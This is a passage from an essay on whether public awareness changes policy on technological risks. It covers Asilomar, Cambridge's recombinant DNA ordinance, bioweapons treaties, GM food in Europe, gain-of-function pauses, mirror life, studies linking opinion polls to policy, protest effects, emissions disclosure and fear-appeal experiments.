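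This was a sensible way to deal with ignorance, but the people at Asilomar left out two important subjects, patents and biological weapons. A few weeks earlier, Berg had been horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco were secretly seeking a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if this had come out, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich. On weapons, David Baltimore, one of the organisers, later said that they had believed "somewhat naively" in a treaty that everyone obeyed, as Jacobsen (2026) recounts in *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen's Biological War*.

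Accounts differ on how the public reacted. Fredrickson, who soon had to turn the statement into official guidelines as director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), remembers respectful coverage. Time's *Doomsday*, from 1977, describes scare headlines and says the scientists had only increased the fear they meant to calm. Both accounts could be true if they refer to different newspapers.

### A city council takes up genetics

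Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory for moderately risky recombinant DNA experiments in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In February 1976 it advertised a public meeting in the classified section of a local newspaper. The notice mentioned a plan to "renovate" space for biological research but not recombinant DNA, and hardly anyone came. Some of Harvard's own biologists objected to the laboratory and invited a city councillor to hear the argument. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how a cover story in the *Boston Phoenix* that June reached the desk of the mayor, Alfred Vellucci.

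Vellucci had been fighting Harvard for years and had once proposed paving Harvard Yard for parking. He called a hearing at City Hall, a recording of which is in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), and told the university's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room didn't know the scientists' abbreviations. He also asked whether the work would be safer somewhere less crowded. When a Harvard biochemist assured him that the work was safe, Vellucci recalled waking up as a boy to find millions of dead fish in the Charles River.

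One of the wilder warnings came from a residents' committee, which wrote that a nuclear accident would at least be quick, whereas death from DNA research might be "lingering and painful", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. On 7 July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. It later extended the moratorium by three months.

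It also asked for a review board. In a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, wrote that he had rejected a board of scientists because the scientists disagreed among themselves and he doubted that he could find experts who hadn't already taken a side. He also rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He chose residents instead, including a nurse, a structural engineer, a nun who worked as a hospital secretary, a former mayor and an infectious disease doctor.

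The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. The council agreed by 9 votes to 0, with even Vellucci in favour. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required laboratories to train their staff, monitor them for escaped microbes and report unusual illnesses. Each university's safety committee needed a member from the community. The ordinance banned the most dangerous class of experiments and set a fine of $200 a day for violations.

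The Cambridge board is good evidence against Lippmann's view that ordinary citizens can't judge technical questions. Its members understood enough to reach a conclusion close to that of most experts, and they added safeguards the experts had left out. But unlike a voter who reads a cover story about biohazards, they spent about 100 hours on one question and could ask Harvard professors for help.

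The delay also hindered research. Baltimore complained to his university that the ordinance prohibited experiments the NIH allowed, and some Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space as far away as New York. The new health commissioner was unsympathetic, writing that the lack of a microbe safe enough for an experiment seemed to him a reason to create one.

### Guidelines without a law

The NIH published guidelines for recombinant DNA research in June 1976. They bound only scientists with federal funding, though most companies chose to follow them. Members of Congress then introduced at least a dozen bills to regulate everyone doing such research. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that two major bills got through committee in 1977 and 1978, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

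The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* blames divisions within Congress. Some members wanted strong penalties, while others trusted scientists or preferred to leave the matter to local governments. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted to let cities set stricter rules than the federal government's, a prospect universities feared. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*, a congressman asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement for the House bill. Sullivan reported in *Legislative the Laboratories* that some of the scientists who had first raised the alarm also lobbied against the strictest proposals, because new findings had convinced them the work was safe.

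Lobbying helped the industry resist regulation, but the evidence about the risks had also changed. About 80% of the experiments used a weakened laboratory strain of bacterium, and specialists at a 1977 conference concluded that it was very unlikely to become dangerous. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in stages and exempted most work with that strain in 1981. Its advisory committee, which by then included people who weren't biologists, rejected a proposal to make all the rules voluntary.

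By the early 2000s, three decades of research had produced no new epidemic. That alone doesn't show the early precautions were unnecessary, because they may have prevented one. The years after 1981 are better evidence, since laboratories then did far more experiments with fewer precautions. If 3,000 similar experiments cause no accident, the chance of one is probably below 1 in 1,000 per experiment, because at that rate 3,000 experiments would pass without an accident only about 5% of the time. This calculation applies only to experiments like those already done, not to work on a much more dangerous microbe.

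Asilomar's supporters see it as a model of scientists taking responsibility. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that letting scientists govern themselves protected their freedom for a while but eventually led to distrust. The history of Cambridge suggests that outside rules could build trust. In 1981 about 200 people in neighbouring Somerville, which unlike Cambridge had no rules, gathered to question a new company, the Genetics Institute, and the city refused it a permit. The company later settled in Cambridge. Another company, Biogen, explained in a document that Cambridge was attractive because "the battle […] has been fought" there, while the surrounding towns were uncertain.

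By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had passed their own rules, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. The rules don't fully explain the cluster, since Biogen's advisers also insisted on being near Harvard and MIT, and Californian companies often moved to towns that left them alone. But strict local rules clearly didn't drive the industry away. Vellucci came to welcome its taxes and jobs. Before a public hearing in 1982, he privately told the head of the Genetics Institute, "I'm going to roast you [...] but don't worry I want you here."

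### The weapons treaty and the Soviet programme

It was much harder for public pressure to limit biological weapons, because one of the governments that had them could keep almost everything about them secret. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. Public anger had helped put the subject on his agenda, though most of that anger was about chemical weapons. In March 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an Army testing ground in Utah after a nerve gas test, and Congress had started asking where the Army stored and moved such weapons. Scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, also lobbied Nixon's advisers.

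Nixon also had military reasons to give up biological weapons. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and developing cheap weapons of mass destruction might mainly help countries that could afford nothing else. Germs were also hard to aim, though the Hoover Institution (2025) warns that advances in genetics could undermine this reason if they let an attacker target some people and not others. The protests therefore pushed Nixon towards a decision that required little military sacrifice, which is not evidence that similar protests could have made him give up nuclear weapons.

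The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but did not provide for inspectors. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that appeared to do civilian research. According to Cobb, the friendly Soviet scientists at Asilomar were involved in the programme.

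In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took the hospital's records. Unlike the people of Cambridge three years earlier, residents had no newspaper that would print the story and no council that could order the laboratory to close, and most didn't know what it made.

Outsiders also had trouble finding out what had happened. Meselson at first thought the meat story plausible. Statecraft's *How to catch a lab leak* describes how an introduction to a Soviet official in Geneva made an investigation possible. Meselson's team reached the city in 1992, talked to families and worked out where the victims had been on the day of the release. Nearly all had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

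The treaty's reputation meanwhile reassured people who might otherwise have been more careful. In June 1982, three years after the Sverdlovsk outbreak, the NIH's advisory committee decided not to add to its guidelines a ban on using recombinant DNA for weapons. Johnson reports that the committee thought the treaty already covered such work, which was true on paper.

Defectors and Western governments finally exposed the programme. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that it had existed and ordered an end to it, but according to a history quoted in *Soviet biological weapons program*, his decree was "not obeyed". Public awareness in democracies helped to bring about the convention but couldn't enforce it on a government that its own citizens were unable to question.

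### Genetically modified food in Europe

Europeans didn't reject genetically modified food at first. In 1996 two British supermarkets began selling a purée made from modified tomatoes. It was labelled as genetically modified, cost less than ordinary purée, and sold well. But later that year American soya beans arrived with modified and ordinary beans mixed together, so shoppers couldn't tell which they were eating.

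The British government had also just lost much of its credibility on food. In March 1996, after years of reassurances, it admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people. In August 1998 the biochemist Arpad Pusztai said on television that genetically modified potatoes had harmed rats in his laboratory. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, judged his experiment too flawed to support any conclusion. By then newspapers were writing about "Frankenstein food", and in 1999 supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their own-brand products.

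The European Union approved no new genetically modified crop or food between October 1998 and May 2004. This moratorium was informal. Five governments, including those of Denmark and France, said in 1999 that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling modified products and tracing where they came from. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay.

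In June and July 2003, Britain held a public debate called "GM Nation?" to find out what its citizens thought of genetically modified crops. People attended hundreds of local meetings and returned about 37,000 questionnaires. More than half of the respondents opposed growing the crops in Britain under any circumstances. But anyone could take part, and people who already opposed the crops had the strongest reason to do so.

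The organisers had anticipated this problem and recruited a control group of 77 people who reflected the wider population and hadn't been active on the issue. At the start, they were less hostile and much more often undecided. In a separate survey of 1,363 people, a little over a third opposed modified food, about one in eight supported it, and many of the rest took neither side. The open meetings had therefore exaggerated how settled the opposition was.

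The control group met twice, with two weeks in between to read and talk about the crops. By the end they were more worried about the risks, though they also saw more value in possible medical uses and benefits for poor countries. So although self-selection explains why the public meetings were so one-sided, an informed public would not necessarily have been enthusiastic. The group had only 77 people, so the result is suggestive at best.

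The evidence did not support the alarm about the safety of eating modified crops. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed 25 years of research by more than 500 independent groups and concluded that genetic modification was not in itself riskier than conventional plant breeding. Critics had a better case on wildlife. British trials published in 2003 found fewer weeds and insects in fields of modified beet and oilseed rape than in fields of the ordinary crops, but more in fields of modified maize. The differences came from the weedkillers farmers used with each crop, not from the modified genes. A ban on all modified crops was a crude response to that problem, but Britain might never have run such large trials without the dispute.

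The losses are harder to measure. In a 2014 analysis of 147 studies, Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim found that modified crops had on average cut pesticide use by 37% and raised yields by 22%. The gains were larger in developing countries, so Europe's own farmers probably lost less than these averages suggest. The averages may also overstate the gains because farmers who choose a new crop may be those who benefit most from it. The effects also reached Zambia, which refused modified American maize during a food shortage in 2002, partly over health fears and partly for fear of losing exports to Europe. Other food arrived, and nobody has a reliable count of how many people the refusal harmed.

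Labelling was the most defensible result, because it gave people a choice and didn't depend on the crops being dangerous. The other EU rules have been slow to change in response to evidence. The NIH relaxed its guidelines within a few years, but EU negotiators took until December 2025 to agree to exempt many gene-edited plants from most of the rules for modified crops. The NIH could change its guidelines after a committee meeting, while changing EU rules requires the agreement of many governments, some of which face voters who remember the scare.

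### Pauses in influenza research

In 2011 two laboratories, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The scientists wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so more easily, and which changes in wild viruses health officials should watch for.

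A US government advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that would help someone repeat the work. It was a difficult case for censorship because the researchers had already presented results at a conference and health officials abroad wanted the information. In January 2012, leading influenza researchers agreed to a 60-day pause, but it lasted about a year. After seeing revised papers, the board reversed its position and supported publication, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. Both journals published in full.

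The dispute over publication distracted from the question of whether anybody should do such experiments. The NIH, the laboratories' main American funder, had approved the research without any wider public debate on that question, and the advisory board saw the papers only after the laboratories had made the viruses.

Accidents did more than the argument over publication to change policy. In 2014 American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and H5N1, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in an NIH building. None of these incidents involved the new ferret viruses, but they showed that even good laboratories make mistakes. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza and two other kinds of virus more dangerous, a type of *gain-of-function* research. It lifted the pause in 2017 and began reviewing projects individually, though it reviewed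 only a handful.

Experts disagreed widely about the danger. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who had led the Dutch experiments, answered that an accident of this kind should happen less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby relied on the general record of accidents in secure laboratories, while Fouchier multiplied together the effects of the precautions in his own laboratory. His method can understate the risk because one mistake may defeat several precautions at once, but the general record may overstate it for an unusually careful laboratory.

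A citizen can't settle this by reading more about influenza, but she can reasonably ask that someone other than Fouchier or his critics calculate the risk before the experiment starts.

Covid-19 later made gain-of-function research widely known, and in the United States the research became a partisan issue. Cobb calls it a mistake to think that such research caused the pandemic, but American intelligence agencies disagree with one another about whether the virus came from a laboratory accident. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a new policy. His order overrode rules that the previous administration had finished a year earlier and that were due to take effect the next day. Officials missed the 120-day deadline for the new policy. American researchers were by then less sure of the rules than they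 had been in 2011, even though the public was far more aware of the issue.

### A warning at least ten years early

Many of life's molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but all known life uses the same form of each kind. Proteins are made of left-handed building blocks and DNA of right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every such molecule. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) warned that nobody should make one.

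Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules. Experiments show that mirror-image proteins don't reliably trigger antibodies. A mirror bacterium might therefore multiply in a person, an animal or a plant with little to stop it. The viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it either, so it could survive unusually well in soil or water.

Adamala and colleagues argue that the bacterium could survive even though most food has the wrong handedness, because some nutrients have no handedness and common bacteria can live on them. They say they can't rule out a global catastrophe, though they don't predict one. They also consider mirror antibiotics and resistant crops, but doubt that anyone could spread them widely enough to protect whole ecosystems.

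Nobody can test the worst case without making the bacteria that might cause it, so this warning relies more on inference than the warnings about fallout or H5N1 did. Its main strength is who signed it. The 38 authors include people who had wanted to make mirror bacteria, and most of the group began as sceptics. Caution would also mean giving up relatively little. Mirror-image molecules may make useful drugs, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell, and the authors want that research to continue. European governments gave up much more when they blocked a whole class of crops.

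The scientists still had to decide whether to say any of this publicly. Al-Qaeda had become interested in biological weapons after hearing its enemies describe them, and a 299-page technical report on a possible doomsday organism might have a similar effect. The scientists first talked privately in small meetings, as Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* recounts. They published the report on 12 December 2024, which permanently ended that secrecy.

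The main argument for publishing the warning was that there was still time to act on it. Adamala and colleagues thought that making mirror life was at least a decade away and would take large investments and major technical advances. James Smith, a co-author, told 80,000 Hours that estimates of the cost run from $500 million to $1 billion. A terrorist could do little with the warning right away, but funders could already use it to refuse grants. If the group had waited until the work was nearly finished, the article would have been far more useful to an attacker, and more people would have built careers on the research.

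Keeping quiet about the danger wouldn't have stopped the research either. Chemists were making larger mirror molecules, and other biologists were trying to build ordinary cells from scratch. Their results would make a mirror cell easier to build even if neither group intended harm. The forum post *Biological risk from the mirror world* argues that people can avoid the danger only if it is common knowledge. A secret agreement among 38 scientists could not have reached every laboratory that might one day try to build a mirror cell.

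This reasoning doesn't justify publishing everything. Adamala and colleagues want rules to keep the production of a mirror cell slow, difficult and expensive, and they ask governments to consider monitoring purchases of some ingredients. Publishing a detailed recipe would undermine these measures. They also reject the idea that a laboratory could safely build a weakened mirror bacterium first, because somebody could then remove its safeguards or copy the method. They write that any research on defences should be open and international to build trust. The Soviet institutes that pretended to be civilian are a good reason for that advice.

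### What scientists and officials did next

In February 2025, 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference. Unlike the first meeting, this one included social scientists, activists and participants from China. They discussed weapons and mirror life, and published 27 statements, each supported by at least a tenth of those present. The organisers had also proposed gain-of-function research, the most awkward topic, but Cobb noticed that hardly anyone discussed it, even with the wider range of participants.

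Further meetings on mirror life followed in Paris and Manchester. ECOticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that two American funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not pay for such work. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders as a step towards government rules.

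The World Health Organization published questions and answers about the danger of mirror life in February 2026. In March the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that "the ability to develop [mirror life] is growing", according to BBC Science Focus. In June scientists were still pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions, according to *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026). In November *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported that detecting mirror organisms may now be possible. Adamala and colleagues had asked for research on detection in case prevention failed.

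*Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that the scientists who issued the warning don't believe anyone is currently trying to make mirror bacteria. That is encouraging, but nobody was close to making them in 2024 either, so it doesn't yet show that the warning has prevented anything. The recommendations and funders' promises also don't bind governments or billionaires with their own laboratories.

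All this happened without marches or city council votes. So far, the decisions have needed agreement from a few foundations and a fairly small group of scientists, most of whom had little to lose. A binding law would need politicians to spend time on an organism that doesn't exist, and very few people are working to persuade them. Smith told 80,000 Hours that a newcomer could probably become their country's expert on mirror life policy within a few weeks or months.

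## Does public concern change policy? Statistical studies

Historians can't easily tell how much public opinion contributed to the test ban or to Europe's rules on modified crops, because each had several other possible causes. Political scientists have tried to avoid this problem by comparing hundreds of government decisions with opinion polls. Policy tends to move with opinion, but it is harder to show that opinion causes the movement, and harder still to show whose opinion matters.

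### Matching polls to laws

The simplest method is to find poll questions whose answers changed over time and check whether policy then changed in the same direction. Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, did this for the United States between 1935 and 1979 and found 357 significant shifts in opinion. When policy changed too, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two thirds of the time. Chance alone would have produced a match half the time, so the connection is real but weak. It was strongest when the shift in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient.

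The sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed 30 such studies in 2003. Opinion had a measurable effect on policy in about three quarters of the tests, and the effect generally remained when researchers took interest groups and parties into account. But he later argued that these estimates are too high, because researchers can only study issues that pollsters have asked about. Pollsters are much more likely to ask about income tax than about who may buy synthetic DNA. Barabas (2016) found that the results depend on whether researchers start from polls or from the issues before Congress, and that polls often leave out policies legislators could adopt.

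When a government does more about a problem, people tend to want less additional action. Political scientists call this a thermostatic response, because it resembles a householder turning down the heating once the room is warm. The loss of interest in nuclear weapons after 1963 fits this pattern. Politicians might also be persuading the public to want what they have already decided to do, but if that were the main explanation, support for a policy should grow after the government adopts it. Political scientists more often find the thermostatic response.

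### Average citizens, the affluent and interest groups

Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, asked whose opinion the US government follows. They took 1,779 proposed policy changes from national polls conducted between 1981 and 2002 and checked whether each was adopted within four years. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with a middle income and among the "affluent", whose income was higher than that of 90% of Americans. They also counted the powerful interest groups for and against it.

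| Whose views | Estimated effect, considered alone | Estimated effect, considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

In the combined analysis, when a fifth of affluent people supported a proposal, it had an 18% chance of adoption, and when four fifths supported it, the chance was 45%. The chance stayed at about 30% however many average citizens were in favour. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence. Newspapers called the United States an oligarchy, but Gilens and Page had not used that word for their result.

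They also found that any policy change is hard to get. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only 43% of the time. Among proposals on which at least one interest group took a position, most groups were opposed in 55% of cases and in favour in only 36%. This matters for technological risks because a safeguard usually requires a new rule, while a company that wants to continue as before only needs Congress to do nothing.

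### Why agreement hides influence

Suppose Congress considers 100 proposals, and average and affluent citizens agree on 90 of them. If Congress always obeys one group, the other still gets its way 90 times. Only the remaining 10 proposals can show whom Congress follows. If the affluent win 6 of those, they seem to have an advantage, but deciding all 10 by coin toss would give them 6 or more wins about 38% of the time.

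The real data are similar. Bashir (2015) found that average and affluent citizens were on opposite sides in only 185 of the 1,779 cases, and that average citizens got the outcome they wanted in 47% of those. This refutes the popular claim that the affluent almost always win. It doesn't show that the two groups have equal influence. Average citizens more often opposed change, and about two thirds of all the proposals failed, so they could often get the outcome they wanted without influencing the decision.

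Bashir also created artificial data in which average citizens had a true effect of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent. When he analysed these data in much the same way as Gilens and Page, the estimate for average citizens was essentially zero in more than a fifth of the trials. Gilens and Page's estimate of 0.03 is therefore weak evidence that the true effect is close to zero.

Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, found a different problem in Gilens's earlier work, which included only proposals where two groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Four invented proposals show how this restriction can produce a false result, even though it seems a natural way to find out which group wins.

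| Proposal | Support among the affluent | Support among the poor | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| B | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| C | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| D | 60% | 80% | 30% |

The affluent support policies A and B more than the poor do, and the poor support C and D more than the affluent do. From A to B, support rises by 40 points in both groups, and the chance of adoption rises from 40% to 50%. From C to D, support rises by the same amount, and the chance of adoption rises from 20% to 30%. If a researcher ranks all four policies from least to most support among the affluent, the chances of adoption are 20%, 40%, 30% and 50%, a clear upward trend. If the researcher ranks them by support among the poor instead, the chances are 40%, 20%, 50% and 30%, with no overall trend, so the poor seem to have no influence. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

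Enns created data in which support from the poor and support from the affluent counted equally, and applied Gilens's method to it. The estimates were -0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, very close to the 0.02 and 0.46 that Gilens found in the real data.

A defender of Gilens could argue that Congress may prefer A and B to C and D because the affluent do. Enns thinks the cause could also be lobbyists, billionaires or the politicians' own views, and the data can't show which. He doesn't claim that the poor have as much influence as the affluent. When he created data in which only the affluent had influence, his corrected method still attributed some influence to the poor, because the two groups agree so often.

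Researchers also dispute the practical stakes. Replying to an earlier article by Enns, Gilens argued in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that the affluent were twice as likely to get the policies they strongly favoured. Enns (2015) calculated in *Reconsidering the Middle* that closing this gap would have changed only about 20 outcomes in more than two decades. Those outcomes could still matter a great deal if they included major laws on tax or corporate regulation.

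For technological risks, comparing the whole public with business is more useful, and it is easier because the two agree much less consistently. Enns estimates an effect of 3.11 for the general public and 2.37 for business groups, a difference within the margin of error. These figures are on a different scale from the earlier ones. The affluent in these studies are not the people who control powerful technologies. Enns points out that two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn enough to qualify as affluent.

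### Why salience matters

Suppose 70,000 voters in a district support a safety rule and 30,000 oppose it, mostly because they work in the industry. If 1 in 100 supporters and 1 in 20 opponents would change their vote over it, a representative who backs the rule gains 700 votes and loses 1,500. If a campaign raises the supporters' share to 1 in 25 without changing anyone's opinion of the rule, the representative gains 2,800 votes and still loses 1,500, so backing the rule now wins votes overall.

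The evidence mostly fits this reasoning. Burstein's review found that public opinion affects policy more when an issue is salient. *Democratic Deficit on Salient Issues* describes research by Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, which found that policy in American states was closer to what the public wanted on salient issues. Politicians also seem to judge public opinion more accurately on these issues, although in general they are no better at it than ordinary citizens.

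Public concern also affects what politicians discuss. According to *Who Leads?*, Congress holds more hearings on subjects such as health and the environment when more Americans name them as the most important problem. *Who Leads?* also compared Twitter messages from legislators and citizens, and found that legislators followed public discussion more often than they led it. They followed their own supporters most closely.

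However, an issue often becomes salient because of a disaster, and politicians might have responded to the disaster anyway. A campaign that raises salience without a disaster could have a much smaller effect. Eisensee and Strömberg's study of disaster relief and busy news days avoids this problem, but it covers only small sums that nobody opposed.

### Rain on the day of a protest

Places with large protests usually have more angry people than places with small ones, so they would probably vote differently even if nobody marched. Researchers can address this by comparing places where it rained on the day of the protest with places where it stayed dry, because rain keeps people at home whatever they think.

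On 15 April 2009, the day American tax returns were due, the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the country. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) compared places where it rained that day with places that had a similar chance of rain but stayed dry. Suppose 500 people attend a rally in a dry town and 300 in a similar wet one, and the Republicans get 1,000 more votes in the dry town in November 2010. Rain on the day of the rallies is unlikely to have affected those votes except by reducing attendance, so the study would attribute the 1,000 extra votes to the 200 extra protesters, or five votes per protester.

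Madestam and colleagues found that places with good weather on the day of the Tea Party protests had stronger local movements, more support for Tea Party positions and more Republican votes in 2010. Members of Congress also voted more conservatively after large protests in their districts. A draft quoted in The American Prospect put the gain at seven to fourteen Republican votes per protester, while the published summary gives only "well above one". Weather also affected attendance at the Women's March of January 2017. Larger marches raised turnout in the 2018 House election and helped candidates from historically under-represented groups.

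The main statistical weakness is that rain falls on whole regions at once, so counties under the same storm are not independent tests. The Tea Party also had an unusual advantage, since one of the two main parties was ready to adopt many of its demands. The nuclear freeze movement did not have that advantage with Reagan.

Daniel Hungerman and Vivek Moorthy used the same method to study the first Earth Day, on 22 April 1970, which was closer to a campaign about technological risks. Where the weather had been bad that day, people were less supportive of environmental protection 10 to 20 years later, especially those who had been of school age in 1970. These places also had more carbon monoxide in the air. If this is right, some campaigns take decades to have their full effect, which most evaluations would miss. But one day's weather is a small cause for effects so long afterwards, and other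 studies need to confirm the results.

Protest can also help the protesters' opponents. Omar Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, after the murder of Martin Luther King, to estimate the effect of violent protests on that year's presidential election. He found that they moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percentage points. He also found that peaceful civil rights protests across the 1960s had helped the Democrats.

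### Making companies publish their emissions

Public awareness can also improve safety without new limits on what companies do. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The following August, a leak at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to hospital. In 1986 Congress required American factories to report their annual releases of about 300 toxic chemicals. The law set no limits on those emissions, but the resulting database, the Toxics Release Inventory, let people look up what nearby factories released.

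The government published the inventory's first figures in June 1989. James Hamilton compared the share prices of the companies listed in it with the prices expected from the stock market's movements that day. The companies lost an average of $4.1 million each in value that day, a small loss for a big manufacturer. Their factories were no dirtier than the day before, but investors knew more about them and may have expected lawsuits, clean-up costs or stricter rules.

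Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose shares fell most went on to reduce their reported emissions by more than others in their industries. Some managers had acted before publication. In 1988 the head of the chemical company Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90% by the end of 1992. Compulsory reporting had made companies add up their own emissions, so it informed the people running them as well as outsiders.

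Between 1988 and 1999, reported releases of the chemicals that stayed on the list fell by nearly half. We can't attribute the whole decline to the inventory, because Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990 and there was no similar group of American manufacturers that didn't have to report, for comparison. Madhu Khanna and two colleagues also found that chemical companies whose share prices had fallen released less waste on their own sites but sent more elsewhere, with almost no change in the total.

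The companies also supplied the figures themselves. The law let them estimate emissions instead of measuring them, so a factory could report a fall by changing its formula. In 2006 Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared companies' reports with readings from government air monitors. When companies reported large reductions, the readings did not always fall by a similar amount. De Marchi and Hamilton also checked the first digits of the reported numbers. In many naturally occurring sets of numbers, about 30% start with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. Measured concentrations of lead and nitric acid followed this pattern, but the companies' figures for them did not. Careless rounding could also distort the digits, so this doesn't prove fraud, but it gives inspectors a reason to check.

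A study of drinking water gives stronger evidence that disclosure can work. From the late 1990s, American water suppliers had to report contaminants and violations to their customers each year. Large suppliers had to mail the report to every customer, while small ones could use cheaper methods. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead followed 517 suppliers in Massachusetts and estimated that mailing the reports cut violations by 30% to 44%. Most customers could not switch suppliers, so complaints and embarrassment probably mattered more than lost sales. However, suppliers did much of their own testing, so these figures are also somewhat uncertain.

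### Rare, technical and secret risks

Studies of polls and laws give only weak support for the idea that public awareness would lead to protection from mirror bacteria or a dangerous AI system. They cover issues prominent enough for a national poll, and the link between opinion and policy is weaker for less prominent issues. Most people have never considered the details of these technological risks, so their answers to a poll may be guesses. A campaign would first have to get people to form opinions and then make them care enough about those opinions to affect votes.

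The protest studies are more encouraging because they show that a few hundred extra people can influence many others. But the protesters already had a grievance, such as a tax bill. Nobody has used the weather to measure the effect of protests against a disaster that had never happened.

Share prices are an especially poor guide to catastrophic risk, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The average damage is $1 billion a year, of which shareholders bear only $10 million and everybody else bears $990 million. Even investors who knew the exact risk would have far too little reason to demand that the company reduce it.

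Disclosure works best for things that inspectors can count and that happen often enough to show a trend. Laboratories could report accidents, and AI companies could report security breaches and failed safety tests, if outsiders checked the figures. These figures would not show how likely the worst case is. Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory after Bhopal, but it has the same limitation, because a factory can halve its yearly emissions and still have a tank that might burst.

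A later American law did require chemical plants to describe their worst possible accident, including how many people a leak might reach. In 1999, before these descriptions were due to go online, security officials warned that terrorists could use them to choose targets. Congress kept them off the internet. Residents can still read them in federal reading rooms, where they may take notes but not make copies.

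## Experiments on what risk messages do to beliefs

A resident who visits one of those reading rooms can learn how far a chlorine leak might spread, but this may not change what she thinks or does. Researchers can test whether a warning changes beliefs or behavior by randomly choosing who sees it. Viewers of *The Day After* weren't chosen at random, so the surveys taken before and after it could also have picked up the effects of other news.

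### How much fear changes

A *fear appeal* is a message that tries to frighten people into taking a precaution. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is a meta-analysis that combines results from 248 samples, with 27,372 participants in total. Most of the messages were about health. On average, a fear appeal moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the recommendation by 0.29 standard deviations, compared with a milder message or none. A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person is from the average.

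Suppose people rate their intention to get a tetanus vaccine from 0 to 100, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. The fear appeal would raise the average by about 6 points. If everyone with a rating above 50 gets the vaccine, 61 people in 100 would get it instead of 50. That is a useful gain for a leaflet, but 39 people would still be unvaccinated.

Fear appeals worked better when they also told people that the recommended action would help or that they were able to do it. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) examined these two kinds of reassurance separately in 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. Telling people that the action would help was associated with a larger effect (0.35, against 0.18 without it), but telling them that they were able to do it made no clear difference.

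| Fear appeals | Effect in standard deviations | People in 100 who act, if 50 would have acted anyway |
|---|---|---|
| All, in Tannenbaum and colleagues | 0.29 | 61 |
| With either kind of reassurance | 0.43 | 67 |
| With neither | 0.21 | 58 |
| Tested on the general public | 0.14 | 56 |
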